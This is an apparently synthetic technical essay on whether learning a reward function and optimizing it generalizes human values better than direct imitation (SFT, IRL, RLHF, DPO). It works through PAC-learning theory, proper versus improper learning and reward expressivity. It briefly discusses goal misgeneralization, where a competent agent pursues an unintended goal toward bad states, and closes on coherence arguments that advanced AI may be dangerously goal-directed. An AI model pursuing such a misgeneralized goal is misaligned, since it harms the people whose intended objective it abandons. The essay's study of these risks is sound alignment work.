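# Whether policies that optimize a learned objective generalize values better than direct imitation

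## Copying behaviour and learning the objective behind it

People can teach a machine to behave as they want by training it to copy examples of good behaviour. They can also use the same kind of evidence to work out what objective the good behaviour serves, and then train the machine to achieve that objective. Either method can work well in the situations that the evidence covers. It is harder to tell which method is more likely to produce the behaviour people want in situations unlike any the machine was shown.

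### Policies, rewards and dynamics

Most work on this question models decision making as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and an agent (a robot, a program, a person) takes an action $a$. The environment's *dynamics* are the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function*, $R(s, a)$, expresses an objective by assigning a score to each action in each state.

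A reward function contains no instructions. To get behaviour out of it, somebody has to find a policy that collects a lot of reward, and the usual measure is the expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

which is the average total reward over many runs, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return that any policy can reach. The states $s_t$ in the formula depend on the dynamics as well as on the policy, so one reward function can have quite different optimal policies in different environments.

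Language models fit the same scheme. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The dynamics are known, since they only append the token to the text. The reward function is not known, and developers have to build it from data. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one can also treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole answer $y$ as a single action. This is convenient when people judge whole answers.

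### Learning from demonstrations

*Direct imitation*, or behavioural cloning, treats a set of demonstrations as an ordinary labelled dataset, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Training looks for the policy with the highest log-likelihood,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

that is, the policy under which the demonstrated actions were most probable. Developers of language models call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and their demonstrations are answers by human experts or by a stronger model. The method needs no reward function and no knowledge of the dynamics. In states that the data do not cover, the policy's behaviour depends on how the neural network happens to extrapolate.

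*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the same demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's observed behaviour, given the expert's dynamics. The learner must then derive a policy from that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice most algorithms alternate between the two steps, adjusting the reward function, then adjusting the policy to do well on it, and repeating until the process converges.

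One version of IRL makes the kinship with copying very plain. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the goal as

$$\max_{r} \sum_{i} \log \pi^{*}_{r}(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi^{*}_{r}$ is the best policy for the reward function $r$, softened so that worse actions keep some probability. (Without the softening, a single slip by the expert would rule out the very reward function that the expert was pursuing.) This is the imitation formula with one substitution. The search still looks for the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, but it considers only policies that are optimal, in the softened sense, for some reward function. Much of the argument over two-stage training is about what that substitution buys.

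### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward function to the choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

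$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred about 88% of the time. The model treats the raters as one noisy judge with one scale of value. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use it for most of their analysis but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption when the comparisons come from many different people.

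The fitted function, normally a neural network, is the *reward model*. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the model after SFT). Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

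*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) inverts that solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons in one supervised step with no separate reward model. DPO does not copy anybody's answers, but it differs from RLHF roughly as direct imitation differs from IRL, because it fits the policy directly to the data.

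### Ng and Russell's claim

The classic argument for learning the objective comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeated the phrase as the presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. Succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate claims, and any one of them can fail without the others.

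*Succinct* means that the objective takes less to write down than the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's test case, which suits the idea well, was a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, each with a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The reward function was therefore a list of 64 numbers, most of them zero, while a policy had to pick a direction in each of 16,384 squares. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrated journeys. A plain copier, which repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Copiers that used a single rule for each region beat the plain copier at first but never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region could not express what the expert did. Succinctness is therefore mainly a claim about how much data a learner needs, and it holds only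 where the objective is simpler than the behaviour it calls for.

*Robust* is the vaguest of the three words. It plausibly means that the reward function still defines the task when events differ from the demonstration. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving. Replaying an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time, but the preferences behind the path (keep a safe distance, avoid collisions, stay in a good lane) apply in any traffic.

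A reward function is *transferable* if a different agent, or the same agent in a different environment, can reuse it. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in the noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless without changing the objective. Gammelli and colleagues add that an expert's best policy may work poorly for a robot with a different body.

All of this is most convincing for the *true* reward function, the one the expert is pursuing. Two-stage training has only an estimate of it, and several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this ambiguity rules out any guarantee of robust transfer for a reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another, even when the two are nearly alike. The policy trained on the estimate also has to extrapolate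 to states it has not met, just as the learned reward does.

### A corridor with a coin

A toy example illustrates these gaps. A walker moves along a corridor of ten squares, and in every demonstration there is a coin on square 10, at the right-hand end. The walker starts somewhere on squares 1 to 5, and a demonstrator presses the right-hand button until the walker reaches the coin. The learner can see both the walker and the coin.

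A network trained to copy may learn the rule "go right" or the rule "step towards the coin". Both fit the data equally well, so which one it learns depends on quirks of the network and its training. Learning an objective does not remove the problem. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both make pressing the right-hand button optimal on every square, so both explain the demonstrations perfectly. Succinctness does not help here either, because "go right" is about as short as either objective.

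The corridor can become unfamiliar in three ways, and they put the two methods to rather different tests.

**New starting situations** are layouts that no demonstration began from, under the same dynamics. If the coin is on square 1 and the walker starts on square 5, the walker moves away from the coin under both the "go right" policy and a policy that is optimal for "reach the right-hand end". It moves toward the coin only if its policy is optimal for "reach the coin". Gammelli and colleagues describe a larger case, in which a robot learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A robot that has copied the expert's turns can fail at any junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned what the good routes had in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, can choose sensible roads in districts it has never seen.

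**Changed dynamics** means that the same actions have different effects. Suppose the coin stays on square 10 but the two buttons swap effects. The copied policy keeps pressing the right-hand button and walks into the left-hand wall. A new policy trained after the swap, with either objective, learns to press the other button and reaches the coin. This training has to happen after the swap, because a policy optimized earlier and then frozen would also press the wrong button.

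**States reached through the learner's own errors** can arise without any change in the world. Suppose the corridor has a side room that no demonstrator ever entered, and the walker enters it by mistake. Gammelli and colleagues explain that a copied policy's small mistakes lead it into states that are rare in the data, where it makes larger mistakes that take it further from the data. A learner that practises on a reward function can enter the side room during training and find its way back, again with either objective. This advantage is less clear for text. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains much about language models, which ordinarily cannot take back a token.

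Swapped buttons and side rooms favour a learner that has an objective and a chance to practise on it, even if the objective is wrong. Only the moved coin exposes a wrong objective.

### Competence and faithful values

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes how an agent's capabilities generalize from how its goal generalizes. It calls the reward that the designers trained for the *intended objective* and the reward that the agent appears to pursue the *behavioural objective*. In these terms, a policy has *retained competence* if it still acts effectively towards some goal in a new situation, and it *generalizes values faithfully* if that goal is the intended objective. "Values" here means what the people who supplied the data wanted.

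Suppose a walker trained with the coin on square 10 is tested with the coin on square 1. A walker that still heads straight for square 10 has kept its competence but is pursuing the wrong goal, while one that gets stuck against a wall has lost its competence, and we can conclude little about its goal. A success rate would not distinguish these failures, because both walkers miss the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that the competent failure may be more dangerous, because an agent with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. Their best-known example is a video-game version of the corridor. A high score can also mislead. A walker that has only learned to go right gets a perfect score while the coin stays on square 10, so a test reveals the goal only where the intended objective and the alternatives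 call for different actions.

### Giving both routes the same data

A fair comparison must use the same data for both methods. A model trained by SFT on demonstrations differs from one trained by RLHF on preference comparisons in both method and data, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of either. Better tests compare direct imitation with IRL on the same demonstrations, or DPO with RLHF on the same preference comparisons. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues train reward models on the data they use for DPO and start both methods from the same SFT model.

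Reward learning can also have other, less obvious advantages in these comparisons. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the reward-learning algorithm could use an exact solver with the true dynamics, while the imitation methods had only the demonstrations. *BC-IRL* (2023) tests robot control with new start and goal positions, and it uses the learned reward to train a new policy in the test setting, giving that policy practice that a copied policy does not get. Such comparisons may well match how people would use the methods, but part of any gain they show comes from the extra knowledge or practice, and only the rest comes from learning an objective.

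With language models the dynamics are known, which removes one of these advantages. Swamy and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to a set of comparisons can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. They nonetheless find that two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, usually works better than training a policy directly on the comparisons. For problems where judging an answer is simpler than producing one, their preferred explanation is that the second stage limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. They identify this restriction with what learning theorists call proper learning.

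## Proper and improper learning

Both terms come from the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which concerns how many examples a learner needs before its answer is likely to be nearly right. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) started the field with roughly the following set-up. A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule $f$ from a known class of rules. It succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a rule $g$ that agrees with $f$ on nearly all examples drawn from the same source. The definition also requires $g$ to belong to the same class as $f$. For example, if $f$ is known to be a formula of a certain shape, the learner must return a formula of that shape.

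Later writers made this condition optional. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call learning *proper* when the learner must return a hypothesis (a candidate rule) from the class $H$ against which it is judged. They call learning "representation independent" when the learner may return a hypothesis from a larger set $H'$ that contains $H$. This is more commonly called *improper* learning, although they remark that there is nothing improper about it. Under this definition, an improper learner may still return a member of $H$.

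In imitation learning, a hypothesis is a policy and an example is a state paired with the expert's action. The class $H$ might be all the policies a network can express, or only those that are optimal for some simple reward function.

### How many examples a finite class needs

The standard argument for a smaller class rests on a short theorem. If $H$ is finite and contains the true rule, it is enough to have

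$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Here $m$ is the number of training examples, which come independently from one probability distribution $D$, and $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses in the class. The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ is the largest error rate we will accept, meaning the probability that the learner's answer is wrong on a fresh case from $D$. The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the probability we will accept of drawing a misleading training sample and missing that target. The learner does nothing clever. It returns any member of $H$ that fits all the examples.

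To prove the bound, we call a hypothesis bad if its error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

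With about a million hypotheses ($2^{20}$), a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, the bound is 370 examples. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to about a trillion, raises it only to 647. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, ruling out half the policies, or even 99% of them, saves very little data. Any restriction that two-stage training places on the policy class would therefore have to shrink it by many orders of magnitude to save much data.

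The bound also assumes that the truth is in $H$. Without that assumption, the learner can only aim to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best member of the class, and the textbook's guarantee for a finite class requires $2\ln(2|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or about 15,300 for a million hypotheses. If the best member is poor, no amount of data will help. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe this as the basic trade-off in choosing a class, since a narrower class protects better against overfitting but commits the learner more heavily to a prior belief.

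Infinite classes need a different measure of size, usually the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For yes-or-no problems, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In that case, a learner can always succeed by returning the member of the class that fits the data best. Such a learner is proper, and according to *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), it never needs more than about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many examples as the best possible learner. So in the simplest kind of learning problem, staying inside the class requires little extra data.

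### Leaving the class to save computation

Staying inside the class can take a great deal of computing time, however. The textbook example is the *3-term DNF formula*, which is three lists of conditions joined by "or". A bank might approve an applicant who is employed and debt-free, or who owns a home and has insurance, or who has a guarantor. *Computational limitations on learning from examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) showed that no fast algorithm can learn these formulas properly unless fast randomized algorithms also exist for a large family of problems that most computer scientists think intractable. The proof turns one of those problems into a learning problem, so anyone who could quickly find a three-term formula that fits the data could also quickly colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

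A learner that may leave the class can easily avoid this difficulty. If we pick one condition from each of the bank's three lists, every approved applicant must meet at least one of the conditions picked. For example, they must be employed, own a home or have a guarantor. The bank's rule is equivalent to requiring an applicant to pass all four checks of this kind. A formula that joins such checks by "and", with at most three conditions in each, is a *3-CNF formula*, and every 3-term DNF formula has an equivalent 3-CNF formula. To learn a 3-CNF formula, the learner starts with every possible check and deletes each one that some approved applicant fails. Valiant proved in 1984 that this procedure works and needs only positive examples. The resulting formula fits the data but may be impossible to rewrite as three lists.

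The larger class does weaken the guarantee. With $n$ conditions there are at most $3^{3n}$ three-term formulas, so the logarithm in the bound grows in proportion to $n$. For 3-CNF formulas it grows like $n^3$. With 20 conditions, at the same accuracy and confidence as before, the bound is about 1,400 examples for the small class and about 148,000 for the large one. (Both figures are sufficient numbers, and the deletion procedure may well manage with fewer when the truth is a three-term formula.)

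The comparison between proper and improper learning is probably the closest textbook analogy to the argument for two-stage training. Proper learning, which restricts the search to a given hypothesis class, takes more computation but offers a better guarantee per example, so improper learning may need more data. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is likewise much more work than a single round of supervised fitting.

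### Problems that only improper learners can solve

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, proved that in problems with more than two labels, even a learner with unlimited computing power can gain from answers outside a class that it knows to contain the truth.

Their construction can be pictured as a town of 100 people, 50 of whom belong to a club. Each member wears a badge that lists all the members, and everybody else wears a blank badge. The learner meets people at random and must predict the next person's badge. Each hypothesis in the class corresponds to one possible club of exactly 50 people.

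Suppose the learner only ever meets the 50 outsiders. After meeting ten of them, it knows only that those ten are not in the club. A proper learner must still name a club of 50. It can do no better than guess among the other 90 people, since it has no information to tell them apart. On average it will wrongly list 22 outsiders, which makes it wrong in about 44% of its future meetings. An improper learner can predict that everybody's badge is blank. This is false, since the club exists, but it is right about everyone the learner meets. The prediction also carries little risk, because if members made up more than 5% of the people the learner meets, 93 meetings would include at least one member with 99% probability, and that member's badge would reveal the whole list.

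The figure of 93 examples does not depend on the size of the town, but the number that any proper learner needs grows in proportion to it. No proper learner succeeds in an infinite version of the problem.

The proper learner fails because it must commit itself about people it never meets. If it knew whom it was going to meet, it could avoid the problem by naming the other 50. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar, more general result. For any finite problem with a reasonable measure of error, a learner that knows the distribution of the unlabelled inputs can learn optimally with a proper method.

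Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a similar gap when an adversary can alter each test input slightly and a predictor counts as right on an input only if it is right on every permitted alteration of it. For any given sample size, they constructed a class of predictors, of VC dimension at most 1, that all label a set of training points correctly but each have their own flaws close to some of those points. A proper learner cannot tell from the training data where the flaws are, so it may pick a predictor whose flaws lie where the test inputs fall. On this class, every proper learner has a robust error above one eighth with probability at least one seventh, even though the class contains a predictor that would make no errors on the same test inputs. Combining these classes gives a single class that no proper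 method learns robustly with any amount of data. Improper methods can learn every class of finite VC dimension robustly, though the number of examples they need is sometimes exponential in that dimension.

In learning from positive examples only, the learner sees only cases that satisfy the rule but is judged on both false positives and false negatives. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) explains that an improper learner can avoid false positives by accepting only the cases that every hypothesis consistent with the sample accepts. The resulting rule usually lies outside the class, so a proper learner has to accept more cases and risk false positives, or accept fewer and miss true ones. For one class, the paper shows that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a deterministic proper learner exists,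 although a randomized one does. Demonstrations loosely resemble positive-only examples, since they show good behaviour and leave bad behaviour unlabelled.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that learning a single predictor that does well on several distributions at once takes substantially more data if the learner must return one fixed member of the class. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows that no proper learner can reach the lowest achievable error when an adversary has tampered with the training data.

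These results rule out the general principle that staying within the class containing the truth is the statistically better way to learn. They are all worst-case results, though, and some of the classes are bizarre, so they don't show that restricting a learner to optimal policies is harmful in practice.

### A looser meaning of "improper"

The fine-tuning literature uses "improper" differently from the textbook. Swamy and colleagues describe improper learning as "having to search over a larger hypothesis class" than a smaller one that contains the target, and they call this the harder problem. This wording has some precedent in the lecture notes *Lecture 5*, where Juba and Lu (2015) define improper learning as learning with a hypothesis from a class that contains the true one and more. But the textbook definition only allows the learner to leave the small class, without requiring a search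 of the larger one, and this added freedom cannot make a problem harder.

Whether a method is proper also depends on the choice of class. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that a network can express, and let $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$, the *optimizer class*, be the set of policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in some class $\mathcal{R}$. DPO is improper relative to $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ and proper relative to $\Pi$. Calling RLHF "proper" therefore assumes that the policy people want is optimal for some reward function in $\mathcal{R}$. If it isn't, RLHF is searching a class that does not contain that policy.

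The textbook meaning has an immediate consequence. Write $m_{\text{proper}}$ for the number of examples that the best proper learner needs, and $m_{\text{improper}}$ for the number that the best improper learner needs. Then for every class, accuracy and confidence,

$$m_{\text{improper}}(\varepsilon, \delta) \;\le\; m_{\text{proper}}(\varepsilon, \delta),$$

because the best proper learner is itself one of the methods that the improper rules allow. Restricting the answers to $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ can never beat every unrestricted method. It can only beat some particular one, and in the comparison that Swamy and colleagues make, that method is maximum likelihood over all of $\Pi$.

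Even this advantage does not follow from the size of the classes alone. The finite-class bound covers the worst choice among all the hypotheses that fit the data, but a real training method favors some of them over others. The town example shows how much this can matter. If the class is enlarged to include clubs of every size, even the empty one, a learner that predicts blank badges until it sees a member counts as proper, and it still needs only 93 meetings. A learner that instead predicts that everyone it has not yet met is a member searches the same class and fits the data equally well, but the number of meetings it needs grows with the town. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz obtain their good learner for the 50-member clubs by having it search this larger class.

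For fine-tuning, this means that a one-step method with a suitable preference for policies that optimize simple objectives could, in principle, do as well as two-stage training on the same data. But Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to restrict training to such policies except by learning a simple reward model and then optimizing against it. This difficulty is a good practical reason to use the second stage, but it does not prove that direct fitting must do worse.

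### The same distribution for training and testing

Every guarantee so far measures error on cases from the same source as the training data. The finite-class theorem holds "for every distribution $D$", meaning that $D$ can be any distribution, provided that the training examples and the test cases both come from it. The first step of the proof depends on this condition, because a bad hypothesis is likely to err on a training example only if "bad" means that it often errs on examples from the same distribution.

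In the corridor with the coin, let $H$ contain only "go right" and the intended policy, "step towards the coin". Since $H$ is finite and includes the correct policy, the bound applies, and 106 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. But while the coin stays on square 10, both policies have zero error under $D$, so a proper learner may return either one, however many examples it sees. Both satisfy the guarantee, which covers only $D$ and no longer applies once the coin moves.

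Some of the results above relax the assumption a little. Montasser and colleagues allow an adversary to alter the test inputs, but the original inputs still come from $D$, and the set of permitted alterations is fixed in advance. The multi-distribution setting lets the circumstances vary, but only among distributions from which the learner has samples. Neither covers a kind of situation that nobody has sampled. In such a situation, restricting the class helps only if the restriction happens to exclude the policies that would go wrong, and we cannot determine whether it does by counting hypotheses.

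## When requiring an optimizer rules out any behaviour

Given a reward class $\mathcal{R}$, two-stage training returns a policy from the optimizer class,

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}) = \bigcup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big\{ \pi \in \Pi : J_r(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') \big\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. This sounds like a real restriction, since most of the things a machine could do don't look like the pursuit of anything. But the definition demands nothing of the objective except that it belong to $\mathcal{R}$, and if $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function, the restriction disappears.

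### Every policy is optimal for something

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, and pay it for its own actions:

$$r_\pi(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects a reward of 1 at every step, and no agent can collect more, so $\pi$ is optimal. This holds for any dynamics and discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call it "rather trivial" to ask whether some reward function makes a given deterministic policy optimal.

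Randomized policies need only a small change. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use a reward function that assigns 1 to every answer the policy might give and 0 to every other answer. The policy is then optimal, but so is any other policy that gives only those answers. A different reward function removes these ties under the softened kind of optimality. If $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and $\pi$ gives every action some probability, then $\pi$ is the only soft-optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues build reward functions for whole answers this way, by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens, and these reward functions correspond one to one with policies.

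A constant reward function is even more permissive, because it gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains a constant function, then $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ equals $\Pi$, whatever else $\mathcal{R}$ contains. In practice, the second stage of training returns only one policy for each reward function, so the outcome also depends on how the optimizer breaks ties between optimal policies.

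Being an optimizer therefore restricts nothing by itself. Any restriction comes from the reward class, together with the way ties are broken.

The corridor with the coin shows why this matters outside the training data. The policy "go right" is optimal for a reward function that gives reward for pressing the right-hand button. If the two buttons swap effects and developers train a new policy on that reward function, the new policy still presses the right-hand button, just as a copied policy would. The learned objective here only encodes the copied habit, so optimizing it again has no advantage over copying the policy.

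### Counting policies on a small map

Suppose a walker on a map of ten cells can move north, south, east or west from each cell. A deterministic policy assigns one of these four moves to each cell, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies. Suppose also that each reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ gives more reward for reaching a particular goal cell sooner. There are ten such functions, one for each cell, so if a fixed rule breaks ties between equally good moves, there are at most ten optimal policies.

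With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, the finite-class bound gives

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}048{,}576 + \ln 20}{0.1} \approx 169 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{\ln 10 + \ln 20}{0.1} \approx 53$$

examples. Excluding more than 99.999% of the policies reduces the bound by about two thirds. The gap widens quickly on larger maps, because the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the logarithm of the number of goals hardly grows at all. On a map of 1,000 cells, the two figures are about 13,900 and 100.

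Ties take back part of the saving. If each goal leaves two equally good moves in six of the ten cells, it has $2^6 = 64$ optimal policies. The class then has up to 640 members, and the bound rises to about 95 examples. With language the growth is much more violent. Joshi and colleagues count only the policies that choose uniformly from some subset of the correct answers. With ten correct answers to each of two questions, a single reward function already has more than a million optimal policies of this kind. (Whether a learner needs to find out which correct answers the demonstrator favours is a separate matter.)

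The figure of 53 also depends on the demonstrator heading for a single cell. A demonstrator who patrols between two cells follows none of the ten policies, so the learner cannot learn the patrol from any number of demonstrations. It could if the reward functions rewarded a chosen move in each cell, but there are $4^{10}$ of those functions, one for each policy, and the bound would return to 169.

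### Reward classes used in practice

**State-only rewards** depend on the agent's state but not on its actions. They therefore can't reward habits, at least where the state keeps no record of past actions. For example, a watchman might walk back and forth between two squares when he could stand still on either. His average reward lies somewhere between the rewards for the two squares, so standing on the square with the higher reward is at least as good. Patrolling is optimal only if both squares have the same reward, and then it ties with standing still. A reward that can also depend on actions can easily make patrolling the best policy.

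Requiring a language model to optimize a reward that depends only on the current state does not rule out any behaviour. The state is the text so far, which includes every token the model has written, so rewarding the state is equivalent to rewarding the actions that produced it.

**Linear rewards** are weighted sums of predefined features. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covers both reward tables with a separate entry for each state and linear rewards, which can handle infinitely many states. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is linear. A policy then belongs to the optimizer class only if, for some choice of weights, no other policy has a higher weighted sum of feature totals. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides what the expert could care about before seeing any demonstrations.

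Skalse and Abate prove that if people rank policies by several reward functions at once, a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum fits some ordinary aims poorly. Suppose an agent can give one unit at each step to either of two charities, and the goal is to make the smaller total as large as possible. The best next gift depends on what the agent has already given, so no reward for the present state and action can express that goal unless the state records the totals.

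**Small networks** limit the reward class by their number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues point out that a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each can express at most $2^{32N}$ reward functions. At 10% error, the finite-class bound is then about 222 examples per parameter, even with a fixed rule for ties. For a reward model with a billion parameters, that is more than 200 billion examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size. The count does not favour reward learning either, since a policy network with as many parameters has the same limit. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

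This leaves the bias of training towards simple functions, which Swamy and colleagues rely on. Large networks trained by gradient descent often learn simpler functions than they are able to represent. Proposed explanations include the training algorithm's bias towards solutions with small weights and the tendency of deep networks to learn smooth functions first. On this account, the effective reward class is a subset $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ of relatively simple functions that the network learns from few examples.

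Swamy and colleagues support this with a test on summarization, in which a reward model picks the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked nearly as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones brought no clear improvement. We would expect this if judging summaries is simple, but the plateau could also arise because the comparisons are too few or too noisy for a larger model to exploit. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ is whatever set of reward functions training tends to find, so nobody can list its members, and it is hard to predict which policies it excludes. Direct fitting also has a bias towards simple functions, in its case simple policies. The argument for two stages therefore depends on cases in which a simple reward function leads to a policy that is not simple.

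### Simple objectives, complicated behaviour and the reverse

In chess, for example, the objective of checkmating the opponent takes a line to state once the rules are known, but nobody can write down the best move in every position. In a maze, the objective is to reach one square, while the policy has to give a direction at every junction. The policy's extra detail comes from the dynamics, such as the rules of the game or the positions of the walls, which the optimizer combines with the objective.

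Swamy and colleagues use the maze to show that learning the objective from comparisons requires some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each preferred to anything else. A learner that learns the best policy directly instead needs comparisons that rank the directions in every cell.

The best chess policy also has a short description: search every line of play and choose the best move. But it is complicated for a network that must produce its move in a limited number of steps, and that is the kind of complexity that matters when developers fit a network to examples.

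The reverse case, a simple policy without a simple reward function, cannot arise for a single deterministic policy if rewards may depend on actions. The reward function $r_\pi$ only has to compute what $\pi$ would do and compare that with the action taken, so it is barely more complicated than $\pi$. A class of simple reward functions therefore includes an objective for every simple habit, good or bad, including "go right", unless something else about the class excludes rewarding actions.

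The reverse case arises with norms that leave the agent some choice. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. This norm is very easy to obey, but no reward function on states and actions makes exactly the four permitted policies optimal. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both best moves in every cell, so an agent that breaks the norm by switching between them is optimal too. A reward function can still make "always north" the only optimal policy.

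Abel and colleagues found such norms in nearly every setting they tried. They sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and computed whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. Some sets had no such function, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. However, Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several components can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

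Norms about chance and possibility raise a different problem. Skalse and Abate observe that no reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since playing rock every time would do equally well. Under softened optimality, a constant reward does make it the only one. They also consider the instruction to remain always *able* to return to the starting state. On a known map, a reward function can penalize each step from which there is no way back, but those penalties fall in the wrong places on a map with different connections. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function can match a non-trivial instruction of this kind under all dynamics. The same sentence can state the norm on a new map, but somebody would have to work out a new reward function for it.

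### Does maximizing utility constrain conduct?

A reward function that rewards a policy for its own actions is also central to a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The dispute began with *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off. An agent can avoid such losses by maximizing expected utility, which means assigning a number to each outcome and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimized agents would appear coherent in this sense. Many readers concluded that such agents would also be goal-directed, meaning that they would consistently steer the world towards outcomes they favour, and that they would be dangerous if they favoured the wrong ones.

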